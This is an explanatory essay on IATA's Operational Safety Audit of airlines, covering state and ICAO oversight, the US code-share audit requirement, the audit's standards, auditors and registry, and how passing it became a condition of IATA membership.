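# IATA's Operational Safety Audit: an industry-run complement to state aviation oversight, and whether AI developers could run one

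## Who oversees airline safety, and why airlines began to audit one another

The IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) is a recurring audit of how an airline manages and controls its operations. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the trade association of the world's airlines, has run it since 2003. IATA has no legal power over airlines and cannot license, fine or ground them. But an airline must pass the audit to belong to IATA, and regulators in the United States, the European Union, China and elsewhere refer to it in their own work. The audit grew out of the way governments divide up airline oversight, which left a gap as airlines began selling seats on each other's flights.

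### Counting accidents

Inspectors and auditors spend their time on manuals, pilot training and maintenance records because accidents are too rare for a few years' record to show much about an airline's safety. The all-accident rate is the number of accidents per million sectors, where a sector is one flight from take-off to landing. It covers every severity, from aircraft damage with no injuries to the death of everyone on board. IATA (2026) put the 2025 rate at 1.32, or 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights. At that rate, an airline with 100,000 flights a year would expect an accident about once every seven and a half years. A regulator can therefore learn very little about an airline of that size from two or three years without an accident, and next to nothing about a smaller one.

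The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency in which states agree minimum aviation standards, also publishes an accident rate. For 2025 it reported 85 accidents on 38 million flights, or 2.2 per million departures. ICAO counted four fatal accidents that year and IATA counted eight, so the two organisations evidently count different events and their rates can't be compared. Regional rates also vary sharply from year to year. Africa's all-accident rate fell from 12.13 in 2024 to 7.86 in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Flying remains the safest form of long distance travel* (2026), but the 2025 figure is based on seven accidents, and one more or one fewer would have moved it by over a point.

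### The home state's certificate

Governments settled the present division of labour in 1944, when they signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago. The Chicago Convention created ICAO, which now has 193 member states. Through ICAO, states adopt common standards for areas such as pilot licences, aircraft maintenance and accident investigation. ICAO does not license airlines and cannot ground them. Its standards apply to an airline only when the airline's home state writes them into national law, and a state whose rules or practices differ is supposed to notify ICAO.

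The home state then applies that law to its own airlines. To carry paying passengers, an airline needs an air operator certificate from the civil aviation authority of the state where it has its main place of business. The authority's inspectors look at the airline's management, crew training, manuals and maintenance arrangements. They are meant to keep inspecting after the authority issues the certificate, and the authority can suspend or withdraw it.

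Other states largely rely on that certificate. Under the Chicago Convention they must recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences, provided the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. ICAO's standards extend the same treatment to operator certificates. A state can inspect a foreign aircraft on the tarmac or refuse an airline entry, but it does not certify the airline again. This spares an airline flying to forty countries from having to satisfy forty authorities, but it makes everyone depend on the quality of the home authority.

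ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* lists regional bodies, other states and even trade associations as organisations to which a state might delegate some of its safety surveillance, but adds that "the ultimate responsibility for safety oversight remains with the States themselves." A state that delegates still needs its own staff who can interpret what the other body sends back.

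### How good are the authorities?

Since 1999 ICAO has audited states, not airlines, under its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP). The auditors work through a long list of standard questions, 790 of them in the edition that ICAO used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of an oversight system: aviation law, detailed regulations, a functioning authority, qualified staff, technical guidance, licensing and certification, continuing surveillance, and the resolution of safety problems once someone has found them. A question that does not apply to a state, such as one about aircraft design in a country that designs no aircraft, drops out. The state's score, called effective implementation, is then

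effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

so a state with 700 applicable questions and 483 satisfactory answers scores 69 per cent. That happens to be the latest world average, which ICAO published in July 2026. The average was about 62 per cent in 2014. Small movements mean little, since ICAO's own documents disagree about the end of 2024: the programme report has 68.67 per cent, while ICAO (2025), in a paper for its Assembly, has 67.71.

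States lose points mostly on enforcement, and evidently find it much easier to pass an aviation law than to hire and keep inspectors who will make airlines fix problems. At the end of 2024 they averaged 78 per cent on aviation law, about 63 per cent on both surveillance and qualified staff, and 57 per cent on resolving safety problems. The contrast is sharpest in West and Central Africa, where ICAO found an average of 82.6 per cent on law, close to the 84.5 per cent in the European and North Atlantic region. On resolving safety problems, West and Central Africa averaged 35.7 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent in the European and North Atlantic region.

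Scores vary more between individual states than between regions. Oman's score is 95.95 per cent, up from 60.47 in 2020, according to the Oman Observer's *Oman ranked 5th globally for implementing air safety measures*. Omobola (2026), in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, reported that Nigeria's score rose from 70.23 to 91.45 after ICAO visited to check its corrections. The clearest published figures for low-scoring states cover only the oversight of aerodromes in Asia and the Pacific, where ICAO (2026) listed scores from 0.93 per cent for Micronesia to 100 for Singapore. By the end of 2024, ICAO had never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen.

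Some of these scores are also old. Micronesia's comes from a 2010 audit, and South Korea's aerodrome score of 98.25 comes from a 2008 audit. States can ask to postpone an audit, and often do. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) records twenty activities and seven postponements in 2025. In the same newsletter, Serkan Simitcioglu, a deputy director in the ICAO branch that runs the audits, saw a need to explore time limits on old results. He joined ICAO in early 2026 from IATA, where he had headed IOSA since 2014.

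A state's USOAP score also does not rate its individual airlines. ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" when it finds a grave gap in a state's oversight, and at the end of 2024 nine of these were open in six states (Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe). Such a concern means that the state is not checking well enough, but according to ICAO's *USOAP Results*, it does not necessarily point to a deficiency at any particular airline. A careful airline may operate under a negligent authority, and the state's USOAP score does not identify it.

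### The American ratings

The United States began rating foreign authorities some years before ICAO did. In January 1990 an airliner of the Colombian carrier Avianca ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, New York. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, responded by visiting 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States. In 1992 it made the visits a permanent scheme, the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA). According to FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016), the scheme assesses foreign authorities, "not individual airlines".

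IASA is cruder than USOAP, but its ratings have stronger and more direct commercial consequences. FAA staff visit the authority, compare it with ICAO's standards under eight headings much like ICAO's critical elements, and put the country in Category 1 (meets the standards) or Category 2 (does not). In May 2005 there were 71 countries in Category 1 and 28 in Category 2. The FAA had not rated the other 94, mostly because none of their airlines had applied to fly to the United States. *Code-Sharing Collectivism* (Rosenkrans, 2010) recounts that when the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 for four months in 2010, American Airlines had to end all its agreements to sell seats on Mexican airlines.

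IASA shares USOAP's limitation, though. An FAA official told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, that IASA does not ensure the safety of any airline in a Category 1 country. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2005) reports the remark in its review of how the government handles the foreign partners of US airlines.

### Tickets on someone else's aircraft

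The gap in this oversight system was in code-share partnerships, in which one airline puts its own flight code on a flight that another airline operates and sells tickets for it. A passenger may buy a ticket from an airline at home, with that airline's code on it, and board an aircraft flown by another company's crew under another country's operator certificate. US airlines adopted the practice quickly because it gave them new destinations and revenue without new aircraft. In fiscal year 2000, six of them had placed their codes on the flights of 38 foreign airlines. By May 2005, GAO found, eight had done so with 85.

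Of those 85 partners, 29 did not fly to the United States. The FAA has no authority to inspect foreign aircraft that never enter the country. Until 2000, the American government relied on the home state's certificate and its own rating of that state's aviation authority for these flights, and did not ask for information about the airline itself. The Department of Transportation (DOT), which must approve each code-share, looked at the likely effect on competition and left safety to the partner's home country.

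The loss of Swissair Flight 111 changed this. The flight, a code-share with Delta Air Lines from New York to Geneva, crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia on 2 September 1998, killing all 229 people on board, 53 of them Americans.

Canadian investigators later traced the Swissair crash to a fire above the cockpit ceiling, probably started by faulty wiring, and it is far from clear that Delta's auditors would have caught that. The FAA could also have inspected the aircraft, since the flight had left from New York. But the crash made people ask who had checked Delta's partner on behalf of Delta's passengers, and the United States did not require anyone to. In 1999 the DOT's inspector general recommended requiring US airlines to audit foreign partners before the department approved a code-share. A House bill to the same effect did not become law, but in 2000 the DOT and the FAA introduced the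 requirement themselves, as the Code-Share Safety Program.

They already had a model in the Department of Defense's safety checks on charter airlines. The department began these checks in 1986, after a crash the year before killed 256 people on a flight carrying American troops, and in 1999 extended them to foreign airlines that carry its staff.

Under the Code-Share Safety Program, a US airline must first get the FAA to accept its auditing method. The airline then audits the partner against ICAO's standards, and the partner corrects any problems the auditors find. The US airline's safety director signs a statement that the partner meets the standards. The FAA reviews the audit report and tells the US Department of Transportation (DOT) whether it objects, and the DOT decides. The airline repeats the audit every two years. The partner's home country must also be in Category 1, so the audit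 adds to the rating rather than replacing it. The requirement to audit a partner before the first shared flight remains in force, according to the DOT's *Code Sharing*. It covers only foreign partners, since the FAA oversees American ones itself.

The arrangement uses contracts to get around the limits of the FAA's authority. The FAA cannot send inspectors to a foreign airline's maintenance base, but an airline that wants American passengers will let its American partner inspect it. One concern is that the US airline hopes to make money with the company it is auditing. FAA officials told GAO that this did not trouble them, because an airline that did the audit badly would expose itself to liability after an accident. The airlines said they kept their safety auditors separate from their marketing departments. Neither answer removes the concern. Liability does deter careless audits, but it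 takes effect only after a crash, and crashes are rare.

### Eight audits where one might do

The program also duplicated a lot of work. Each US airline had its own audit method, which the FAA allowed as long as it covered the relevant ICAO standards, and some airlines added requirements from the Department of Defense or practices of their own. A foreign airline with three American partners could therefore expect three audits every two years, with overlapping but different checklists, and would have to prepare for each visit and respond to each set of findings. The government's reviews also overlapped. Between 2001 and 2004, the FAA and the Department of Defense both reviewed the same 203 audit reports and reached the same conclusions about the airlines.

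According to GAO, the eight US airlines had 108 code-share arrangements with 85 foreign airlines in May 2005, and six of the eight had 18 partners in common. If every arrangement brought its own audit, 23 of the 108 audits in each two-year cycle, about a fifth, duplicated another US airline's. This was wasteful, though manageable for the US airlines. The burden was heavier for foreign airlines with several US partners, and the estimate leaves out any audits by airlines from other countries. The extra audits did not necessarily improve safety, since the auditors were looking at the same manuals and hangars, and no airline outside the partnership had a right to see what they found.

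IATA was well placed to organise a common audit. Airlines had founded it in 1945, and its members audited some partners and were audited by others. It already assigned the two-letter codes used in code-shares. It could write a single set of requirements, based on ICAO's standards with industry practice added, and arrange for one audit whose report any partner could use. IATA said IOSA was meant to make flying safer and eliminate redundant audits. The FAA accepted it as a method for partner audits in 2004.

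IATA's members also had a financial interest in the change. An airline that relied on an IOSA report no longer had to pay for its own audit of a partner, because the partner paid to be audited. Some US airlines still held back. Officials at one thought the audit too expensive for small foreign carriers, and officials at another wanted to keep seeing their partners' operations for themselves. They were free to do so. An airline that declines an IOSA audit breaks no law, but it could lose its place in IATA and the business of any partner that requires the audit.

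## How the audit works: standards, auditors, findings and the registry

An airline that decides to take the audit starts with the IOSA Standards Manual, IATA's list of everything the auditors may check. The manual contains 916 mandatory standards (IATA, 2026). They cover eight areas of an airline's work: organisation and management, flight operations, operational control and dispatch (planning flights and following them from the ground), aircraft engineering and maintenance, cabin operations, ground handling, cargo, and security. The manual also contains recommended practices, which are optional. IATA sometimes makes a recommended practice mandatory, as it did with several in the 2026 edition.

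### What the manual requires

Lillywhite's 2022 presentation for IATA, *The future of safety-auditing*, gives the example of FLT 2.2.14, a flight operations standard. It requires an airline to train its pilots in crew resource management, meaning how a crew shares out work and catches its own mistakes, and to use instructors trained in human factors. Another standard, which IATA uses on its website to illustrate the manual, requires the airline to give its pilots familiarisation training. For both standards, auditors check that the airline has written the requirement into its own manuals and that its staff carry it out.

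IATA takes most of the technical content from its own publications and ICAO's standards, and some from American and European regulations. Where a standard draws on both the American and the European rule, IATA must write it to the less stringent of the two, according to its *IOSA Program Manual (IPM)* (2024), which sets the rules for the audit. An airline under the stricter regulator therefore gains nothing from such a standard, since its own inspectors already demand more. Jim Anderson, an IATA audit adviser, explained in 2010 that the association had to avoid requirements that a large share of the world's airlines could not meet (Rosenkrans, *Delving Into IOSA*, 2010).

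The manual goes beyond government rules mostly in areas that governments regulate lightly. Aviation authorities in most countries do not oversee ground handling, the loading and servicing of aircraft between flights, so an IOSA auditor may be the first outsider to check how an airline controls it. By 2010 IATA had added a recommended practice that airlines run a programme to reduce runway incursions, cases where an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. US Airways expected its 2011 audit to confirm that it had a working safety management system (a formal process for finding and reducing risks), which American law did not yet require.

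A new standard with no basis in ICAO's rules should be supported by a formal risk assessment. An oversight group, which included US Airways in 2010, reviews proposed changes, and the head of IOSA at IATA gives final approval. IATA normally publishes a new edition of the standards each year, while governments usually take much longer to change a regulation. Airline safety managers said at Rosenkrans's symposium that IATA's faster pace was one of the audit's attractions.

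### Months of preparation

US Airways had its first IOSA audit in September 2003 and was preparing for its fourth when Rosenkrans wrote. Staff worked full-time on preparation for six to eight months before each audit. Much of that time goes to paperwork. For every item in the standards manual, the airline must identify the passage in its own documents that covers it, then send IATA the complete list and the documents at least three weeks before the visit. IATA also tells airlines to audit themselves against the same checklist, early enough to fix what they find.

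Nick Lacey, whose firm Morten, Beyer & Agnew carried out IOSA audits, thought preparation was probably their main benefit. Problems an airline fixes while preparing never appear in the auditors' count, so the number of findings reflects how hard the airline prepared as much as how it normally operates. Anderson said that diligent airlines had very few findings and that some others had over 400. Lacey's firm had seen everything from none to more than 200 on a first audit, and the airline with more than 200 failed to fix them in time. Other airlines asked for a preparatory visit but gave up after looking at the requirements, so they don't appear in the registry.

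### Five days on site

According to IATA's *IOSA* (2006), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, about six auditors spent five days at the airline in the early years. That is about 30 auditor-days, and IATA now plans at least 30 for a single airline. The team must visit the airline's headquarters or an operating base in a week when the airline is flying. For renewals, auditors now review documents and records remotely first.

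On site, the auditors read records and interview managers and the people who do the work. They must also watch certain operations, including flights and simulator sessions. Anyone who observes a flight for IATA must have spent at least a year as a captain on large aircraft. If the airline contracts out maintenance or baggage handling, the auditors try to see the contractor too. If they can't, they check how the airline supervises it.

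When auditors checked everything, they had to work quickly. Thirty auditor-days for about 900 items comes to about 30 items per auditor per day, or some 16 minutes each in an eight-hour day, before allowing any time for meetings, observed flights or writing up.

If an auditor decides that the airline does not meet a standard, the auditor records a finding, cites the standard and provides supporting evidence. If the airline does not follow a recommended practice, the auditor records an observation. The auditor discusses each finding or observation with the airline and tries to reach agreement. For certain designated items, IATA accepts a detailed plan to comply in place of compliance, an option it calls Active Implementation. In about the first 160 audits, auditors recorded over 5,000 findings, or roughly 31 per audit.

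### Closing the findings

The visit ends with a closing meeting, and the main deadlines run from that day. The airline has 45 days to agree on a corrective action plan with IATA, which must include the root cause of each problem. It must correct every finding but does not have to act on observations. An auditor or an IATA employee checks the evidence before closing each finding. An airline taking the audit for the first time has 12 months to close all its findings, after which IATA checks the report and adds the airline to the registry.

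Registration lasts 24 months, which IATA counts from the audit's closing meeting, not from the day the airline joins the registry. Suppose a new airline's closing meeting is on 1 March 2026. The airline may take until early 2027 to close its last finding, but its registration still expires on 1 March 2028. To keep the same anniversary, its renewal visit would have to end no more than 180 days before expiry, so no sooner than early September 2027.

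An airline stays on the registry while it works through the findings of a renewal audit, so it can be listed with known, unfixed faults for up to about six months. If it has not closed the findings by the time its registration expires, IATA removes it, with two main exceptions. IATA can allow up to 120 more days for extenuating circumstances, or accept a temporary fix for up to 180 days when the permanent one depends on an outside body such as a training provider. In both cases, IATA puts a note beside the airline's name. If an airline disputes its removal, IATA cannot remove it until the dispute process ends, and that process can go as far as international arbitration.

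Between audits the airline largely monitors itself. It must tell IATA within 30 days about accidents and serious incidents, new aircraft types, sanctions by a regulator or serious financial trouble, and IATA can respond by suspending the airline or ordering an extra audit at the airline's expense. The registry listed 449 airlines in May 2026, including 94 that were not IATA members. It does not show how many findings an airline had. IATA also discourages airlines from advertising a clean audit, because it does not want them to treat zero findings as the mark of success.

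### Who sends the auditors, and who pays them

For most of the audit's history, IATA wrote the standards and kept the registry but left the auditing to outside firms. It accredited the firms, they bid for the work, and the airline chose one. The journalist David Learmount, writing in the audit's first months, put the usual bid at about $150,000, plus another $15,000 to IATA for handling. The small Norwegian airline Widerøe was angry about the price, and about the $600 it had paid for a standards manual that mostly repeated European rules it already followed. British Airways saw no value for money either, because the British regulator would not inspect it any less in return.

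IATA dropped its $15,000 fee for 2004 after small airlines complained, according to Flight International, and by 2006 it was giving the manual away. The price of the audit itself also seems to have come down. In a leaflet from 2015 or later, ALTA, the Latin American airlines' association, put a first audit at around $75,000 plus the auditors' travel.

IATA had accredited four firms when Learmount wrote, seven by early 2006 and eight by 2010. One of the first was United Airlines, which had its own code-share partners to audit. To check the firms' work, IATA sent observers to a sample of their audits and inspected each firm's headquarters once a year. The arrangement had some obvious weaknesses, since an airline could choose among competing firms, and a firm's auditors could advise the airline on a preparatory visit before returning to audit it.

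IATA has since taken over the auditing. In *IOSA Risk-based Approach* (2022), it announced that it would bring the work in-house over about three years while changing the audit method. It carried out 25 audits of the new type in 2023 and recruited 150 auditors for them, according to its *IOSA and the Evolution of Global Aviation Safety Standards* (2024). In February 2024 the outside firms were still doing conventional audits, while IATA did the first-time and new-style ones, according to its *IPM Edition 16 Temporary Revision 1* (2024). Under the rules in force since October 2024, the firms have no role. Four firms were left by then, and one of them, ARGUS PROS, had already begun selling help with the change, as its *PROS Support Program White Paper* (2024) shows.

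IATA's reasons were partly financial. Lillywhite's slides listed "financial autonomy and sustainability" among the problems of the old model, along with the consistency and performance of auditors. IATA also expected its own auditors to apply the standards more uniformly than auditors from several competing firms.

Most auditors are freelancers. IATA looks for at least five years' experience in airline operations and ten previous aviation audits, then trains candidates and tests them every year. For flight operations, it recruits airline pilots who are free for at least three audits a year. IATA picks the team for each audit and must take conflicts of interest into account. The airline may reject one auditor without giving a reason if it does so 90 days ahead.

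The airline still pays for the audit, which raises a question about bias, though it can no longer shop around for an auditor. It pays IATA the full cost, and IATA does not start or continue work without payment. According to IATA (2023), the airline also covers the auditors' travel and hotels. IATA used to supervise firms that audited airlines, and could drop a firm that did the job badly. Today, with no firm in between, IATA writes the standards, chooses and trains the auditors, checks their reports and decides who stays on the registry.

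Some checks on IATA remain. Its quality assurance office must operate independently of the managers who run the audit, though both belong to IATA. Outside bodies that show a need can ask to review the management system. The FAA was going further in 2010, when one of its managers, John Barbagallo, said it audited IATA itself and assessed every code-share audit.

### Who may read the report

The report belongs to the airline that paid for the audit. IATA stores it, but can release it only with the airline's permission. A potential code-share partner can see from the public registry that the airline has passed, then ask to read the full report. If the airline agrees, the partner signs a non-disclosure agreement with IATA and gets access. The partner then has the same responsibility as if it had done the audit itself, and must monitor the airline afterwards.

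Airlines had requested audit reports about 200 times by early 2006, and they exchanged 4,650 in 2021, according to Lillywhite's figures. In 2006 IATA counted each request as one audit that an airline no longer had to do. It cannot still be counting that way, because it now puts the total saved since the program began at a little over 6,400 audits. Many of the 4,650 reports probably went to partners that would never have sent their own auditors.

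A regulator that wants to read an audit report must tell IATA why and get the airline's consent, although an airline may also give its own regulator a copy where national law calls for it. IATA refuses access to anyone whose laws might force them to publish the report, which could rule out a public body covered by a freedom of information act. IATA can use the reports for statistics as long as nobody could identify an airline from the results. Passengers see only the registry. Airlines might be less frank with auditors if the reports were public, but the rules also let an airline withhold its report from its regulator, and American investigators later complained about the consequences.

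### Fewer standards, more problems

Under the conventional method, every audit covered the whole checklist, including minor standards the airline had repeatedly met. IATA's new method, risk-based IOSA, applies to renewals, while first-time audits still cover the whole checklist.

IATA first rates each standard as high, medium or low priority for the industry as a whole, based on its links to accidents, how often airlines fail it, and what specialists think. It then adjusts the ratings for the particular airline, using its previous audits, the kind of flying it does and any recent events. If aircraft around the world have been running off runways more often, for instance, the auditors will spend longer on the standards for landing and braking. They check low-priority standards less often. Only the auditors see the ratings, so the airline does not know which standards are less likely to be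 checked.

Auditors use the time saved to go into greater depth and to carry out a new maturity assessment. A conventional auditor could record only whether an airline met a standard. The maturity assessment uses a five-step scale (low, basic, established, mature and leading) to rate how well the airline's systems work. It covers the safety management system, crew training, flight data analysis and operational control. IATA's sample result is 2.7, in the "established" band.

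For now the score has little effect outside the airline. IATA gives it to the airline in a separate document and leaves it out of the audit report that partners can ask to read. Registration still depends on conformity with the standards. IATA has raised the possibility of longer gaps between audits for airlines that score well, but the 2024 rules kept the gap at 24 months for everyone. If IATA makes that change, airlines will have more reason to dispute their scores with the auditors.

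In 2025, IATA's auditors carried out 229 risk-based audits. They found on average twice as many non-conformities as in conventional audits, while checking fewer standards. IATA has not published the underlying numbers, such as how many non-conformities the auditors found or how many standards they left out. If they checked two-thirds of the standards in the manual, for example, they found three times as many non-conformities per standard checked as in conventional audits.

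The conventional auditors probably missed a good deal, which is hardly surprising at a quarter of an hour per item. The new audits concentrate on the standards where problems are most likely, which can explain a higher rate of findings per standard but not a higher total. The conventional auditors checked those same high-priority standards along with all the others, so if they had caught everything, their total should have been at least as high.

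The result may have other explanations. The airlines audited in 2025 may have been in worse shape than those in the comparison group, or less ready for an unfamiliar method. IATA warned that a first risk-based audit would take extra preparation. Its own auditors may also be stricter than the audit firms were, perhaps because airlines no longer choose them, and in that case the old audits were too lenient as well as too quick. The count may include observations, which matter less than findings. IATA also has an interest in showing that its takeover succeeded, but the result reflects badly on audits it supervised for twenty years, so it has a reason not to exaggerate.

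If the result holds up, an airline on the registry before 2025 had fixed every problem its auditors noticed, but they had perhaps missed as many again. Those airlines were not necessarily unsafe, since a non-conformity can be as small as a missing paragraph in a manual. But partners and regulators would have been relying on a weaker check than they may have supposed, and most of the accident figures IATA cites for registered airlines come from those years. The new method can also miss faults, because auditors may not check a low-priority area for several years.

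## How the audit became a condition of IATA membership

At their 2003 general meeting in Washington, IATA's members endorsed the launch of the audit and agreed to take it. Flight International reported that every member would have to register by January 2006, but mentioned no penalty for missing the date. The first audit took place after the meeting, at Qatar Airways in September 2003.

### A target without a penalty

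IATA estimated that a common audit could save the industry $3 billion. The savings depended on partners and regulators accepting an IOSA report in place of their own checks, and in late 2003 the major regulators did not accept one. Mike O'Brien, who ran the audit, admitted to Learmount that it would have a "credibility problem" until they did. British Airways, which expected no relief from its own regulator, said it would not apply, although its chief executive sat on IATA's board. Widerøe objected to the price. Both airlines had reason to hold back, because the first to join paid at once but would save money only when enough others had joined.

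IATA's own dates also slipped. The general meeting had endorsed a target of the end of 2005, but by late 2003 the board had approved the end of 2006. Yet in July 2004, when the FAA accepted the audit for code-share partners, IATA (2004) still gave the 2005 date and said members had "committed" to it. In early 2006 the registry held 90 airlines and IATA had about 260 members, so about two-thirds or more of them had missed that date.

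### The board adds a penalty

On 9 December 2005, IATA's board made the audit a condition of membership. Members had to contract for an audit by the end of 2006 and complete it by the end of 2007, or lose their membership. Giovanni Bisignani, IATA's director general, announced the decision in a speech six days later (IATA, 2005). Flight International called this an "unexpected step", since IATA had designed the audit as voluntary. IATA had already been aiming to audit every member for more than two years, so only the threat of expulsion was new.

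Bisignani described August and September 2005 as among the industry's worst periods ever for safety. European governments were also turning to public blacklists of unsafe airlines. IATA disliked the blacklists and was promoting its registry as a better guide, but this was hard to argue while most of its own members were not on the registry. Most large airlines were already taking part in the audit. IATA expected 140 airlines, carrying 70 per cent of international scheduled traffic, to be in the audit process by the end of 2005, so the new rule would mainly affect smaller carriers.

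The general meeting in Paris approved the rule in June 2006. According to IATA, new applicants would have to pass the audit before joining, and Bisignani promised no exceptions for existing members after the deadline. Bisignani (2006), in *We Need to Do Even Better*, also gave members a separate deadline, the end of 2008, to correct all their audit findings.

IATA's documents give different dates for the rule because it took effect in stages. Some give 2006, when the members voted and the rule began to apply to newcomers. Others give the end of 2007, the deadline for existing members to finish their audits, or 1 January 2009, by which time every member was supposed to be on the registry.

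### What an airline stood to lose

Losing IATA membership probably harmed an airline less than one might expect, because the systems IATA runs for settling what airlines owe one another for shared tickets were also open to non-members. IATA's *Annual Report 2006* (2006) counted 300 airlines in its clearing house, when the association had about 260 members. An expelled airline did lose its say in the association, and Bisignani warned in June 2008 that only registered carriers would have seats at the next general meeting.

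Absence from the registry was the larger commercial problem. Bisignani wrote in 2006 that the major airline alliances, groups of carriers that coordinate routes and sell each other's flights, had adopted the audit as their measure of safety. In 2023 IATA said that registration was a condition of membership in all three global alliances and in several regional airline associations. Registered applicants may still face further checks. SkyTeam's *Airline member requirements* describes teams of auditors from existing members, who examine a candidate's safety, security and other arrangements before it joins.

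Code-shares worked in a similar way, since an airline without an IOSA report depended on each American partner being willing to send its own auditors. Reputation mattered too. Flight International expected that passengers with more choice of airline would care more about safety, and that a place on IATA's list could become a selling point.

These pressures were weak for some airlines. The low-cost carriers had good safety records and stayed out of IATA. A small carrier with no alliance and no foreign partner also had little to lose by leaving. But the two early objectors, British Airways and Widerøe, stayed. Both appear in the May 2007 member list in IATA's *Annual Report 2007* (2007), so both must have signed up for an audit by then. At a US hearing in 2010, Mark Lennon of British Airways, speaking for the Oneworld alliance, said it was "very unusual" for him to have a reason to refuse anyone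 an IOSA report, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2010).

### Help for weaker airlines

IATA began helping airlines prepare half a year before its board made the audit compulsory. On 31 May 2005, it announced a free programme called Partnership for Safety (IATA, 2005), aimed first at Africa, where Bisignani put the accident rate at 12 times the world average. IATA invited airlines to week-long seminars on the standards, then sent people to carry out a gap analysis, a trial audit that shows an airline which standards it would fail. It kept advising the airline while the airline looked for money to fix the problems.

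By March 2006 IATA had carried out twelve trial audits. By the end of that year it had held 17 seminars. The eight in Africa drew 200 people from 45 airlines and 201 from civil aviation authorities. IATA extended the programme to Latin America, the Middle East and Russia. By April 2009 it had spent $3 million helping 180 airlines, about $17,000 each. That was enough for a diagnosis and some advice, but an airline that needed more instructors or a better maintenance department had to find the money elsewhere. Boeing and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney supported some follow-on training.

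From 2008, IATA also paid its members' fees for the audits themselves, then about $50,000 each. It committed $22 million (IATA, 2008), enough for some 440 audits at that price. This dealt with Widerøe's complaint for a while, but airlines now pay the full cost again.

Progress was slow at first. In October 2006, three months before the deadline, Breaking Travel News' *African airlines prep for IOSA deadline* reported that 25 of IATA's 29 members in sub-Saharan Africa were "in the process". Auditors had visited only six of these. Another eight had signed a contract, and eleven were still choosing an audit firm or finalising an agreement.

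### Three deadlines and 21 departures

An airline that missed a deadline lost its membership 90 days later. The notes to IATA's final announcement (2009) list how many airlines left at each stage.

| Deadline | What a member had to have done | Members that left |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2006 | Signed a contract for an audit | 6 expelled |
| 31 December 2007 | Completed the audit | 3 expelled, 3 resigned |
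| 31 December 2008 | Closed every finding and joined the registry | 8 resigned, 1 expelled |

The main text of the announcement leaves out the three airlines that resigned in 2007, so accounts based on it give a total of 18 instead of 21. Even 21 airlines were only about 8 per cent of the 2006 membership, and Bisignani said they carried less than 1 per cent of the traffic.

The threat of expulsion evidently persuaded members whom a target date had not. In April 2006, 52 per cent of them had been audited or had signed up for an audit. That month Bisignani told them that any airline without a contract would be "out of IATA. Full stop", as quoted in Air Transport World's *Other News* (2006). By the end of the year the figure was 97.5 per cent. Many had only signed up, though, and in January 2007 auditors had yet to visit 117 of the 250 members, according to Flight International.

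About half the members then left their first audit until 2007. The audit firms carried out 230 audits that year, including renewals and audits of non-members, 38 of them in December. The rush may have made the auditors less thorough. Airlines had 12 months to resolve an audit's findings, which was even harder than getting audited. Flight International reported in early 2008 that three airlines had already run out of time and would have to start again.

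The last deadline led to fewer expulsions than Bisignani expected. In February 2009 the registry included 204 IATA members (IATA, 2009), and IATA was still checking the paperwork of another 21. Bisignani told reporters that he expected to expel several, perhaps more than ten (FlightGlobal). IATA expelled one on 31 March. The other twenty passed, so all 224 remaining members were registered.

There may be an innocent explanation. Several airlines had sent in their evidence very late in 2008, and IATA may have needed time to read it. Six or seven others had already resigned because they knew they could not pass, so the airlines still waiting were presumably the stronger ones. But IATA was judging the evidence while facing the loss of up to a tenth of its members, which gave it a reason to be generous. It has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell how strict it was.

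### Which airlines left

IATA did not name the airlines it expelled. In early 2007, according to Aviation Week's *IATA Sheds Light on IOSA Offenders*, Bisignani would say only that the first six were "very small airlines you probably never heard of", from Latin America, Asia and Russia. The 2009 announcement gave numbers but no names. Withholding the names spared the airlines some of the embarrassment that was supposed to make expulsion a deterrent, and it fit poorly with IATA's boast that the registry was "transparent for all to see".

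About twenty airlines on IATA's member list for May 2006 are missing from the list a year later. They include Samara Airlines of Russia, Turkmenistan Airlines, Aero Asia of Pakistan and Aero California of Mexico, which would fit Bisignani's description. Their absence does not prove that IATA expelled them. Other airlines, such as BWIA West Indies Airways, disappeared from the list because they had gone out of business, and an airline could also leave for reasons of its own.

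Even for a named airline such as Air Tanzania, it is hard to be sure why membership ended. The Citizen's *Air Tanzania's IATA Clearing House membership reinstated*, which covered the airline's later return to the clearing house, says it lost its membership in 2008 because it had not paid what it owed through that system. In December 2008, eTurboNews reported that the airline had failed to meet IATA's standards and that Tanzania's aviation authority had withdrawn its operating certificate. Both accounts may be partly true, since an airline that cannot pay its bills is likely to struggle with an audit.

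IATA said the eight airlines that resigned in 2008 needed more time and that it was working with those that had missed the deadline. It is unclear how many of the 21 later rejoined, because nobody outside IATA has a full list.

IATA can still expel any member that lets its registration lapse. It removed Air Zimbabwe from the registry in June 2012 for failing to renew, according to The African Aviation Tribune's *Air Zimbabwe suspended from IATA* (2012). Removal from the registry does not end membership at once. In a statement carried by eTurboNews' *Air Zimbabwe has not had its membership revoked*, IATA said the airline was still a member but had 90 days to renew its registration. Under the current rules in IATA (2026), an airline must be on the registry before IATA will approve its membership application, and must stay on it to remain a member.

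### The registry since 2006

The registry has more than quadrupled since the Paris vote, and most of the growth came before the last deadline or soon after it.

| Count | Airlines on the registry | IATA members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA, June 2006 | 102 | 89 | 13 |
| IATA, June 2008 | 206 | 146 | 60 |
| IATA, April 2009 | 308 | 224 | 84 |
| IATA, 2023 | 417 | 310 | 107 |
| IATA, December 2024 | 440 | 338 | 102 |
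| IATA, May 2026 | 449 | 355 | 94 |

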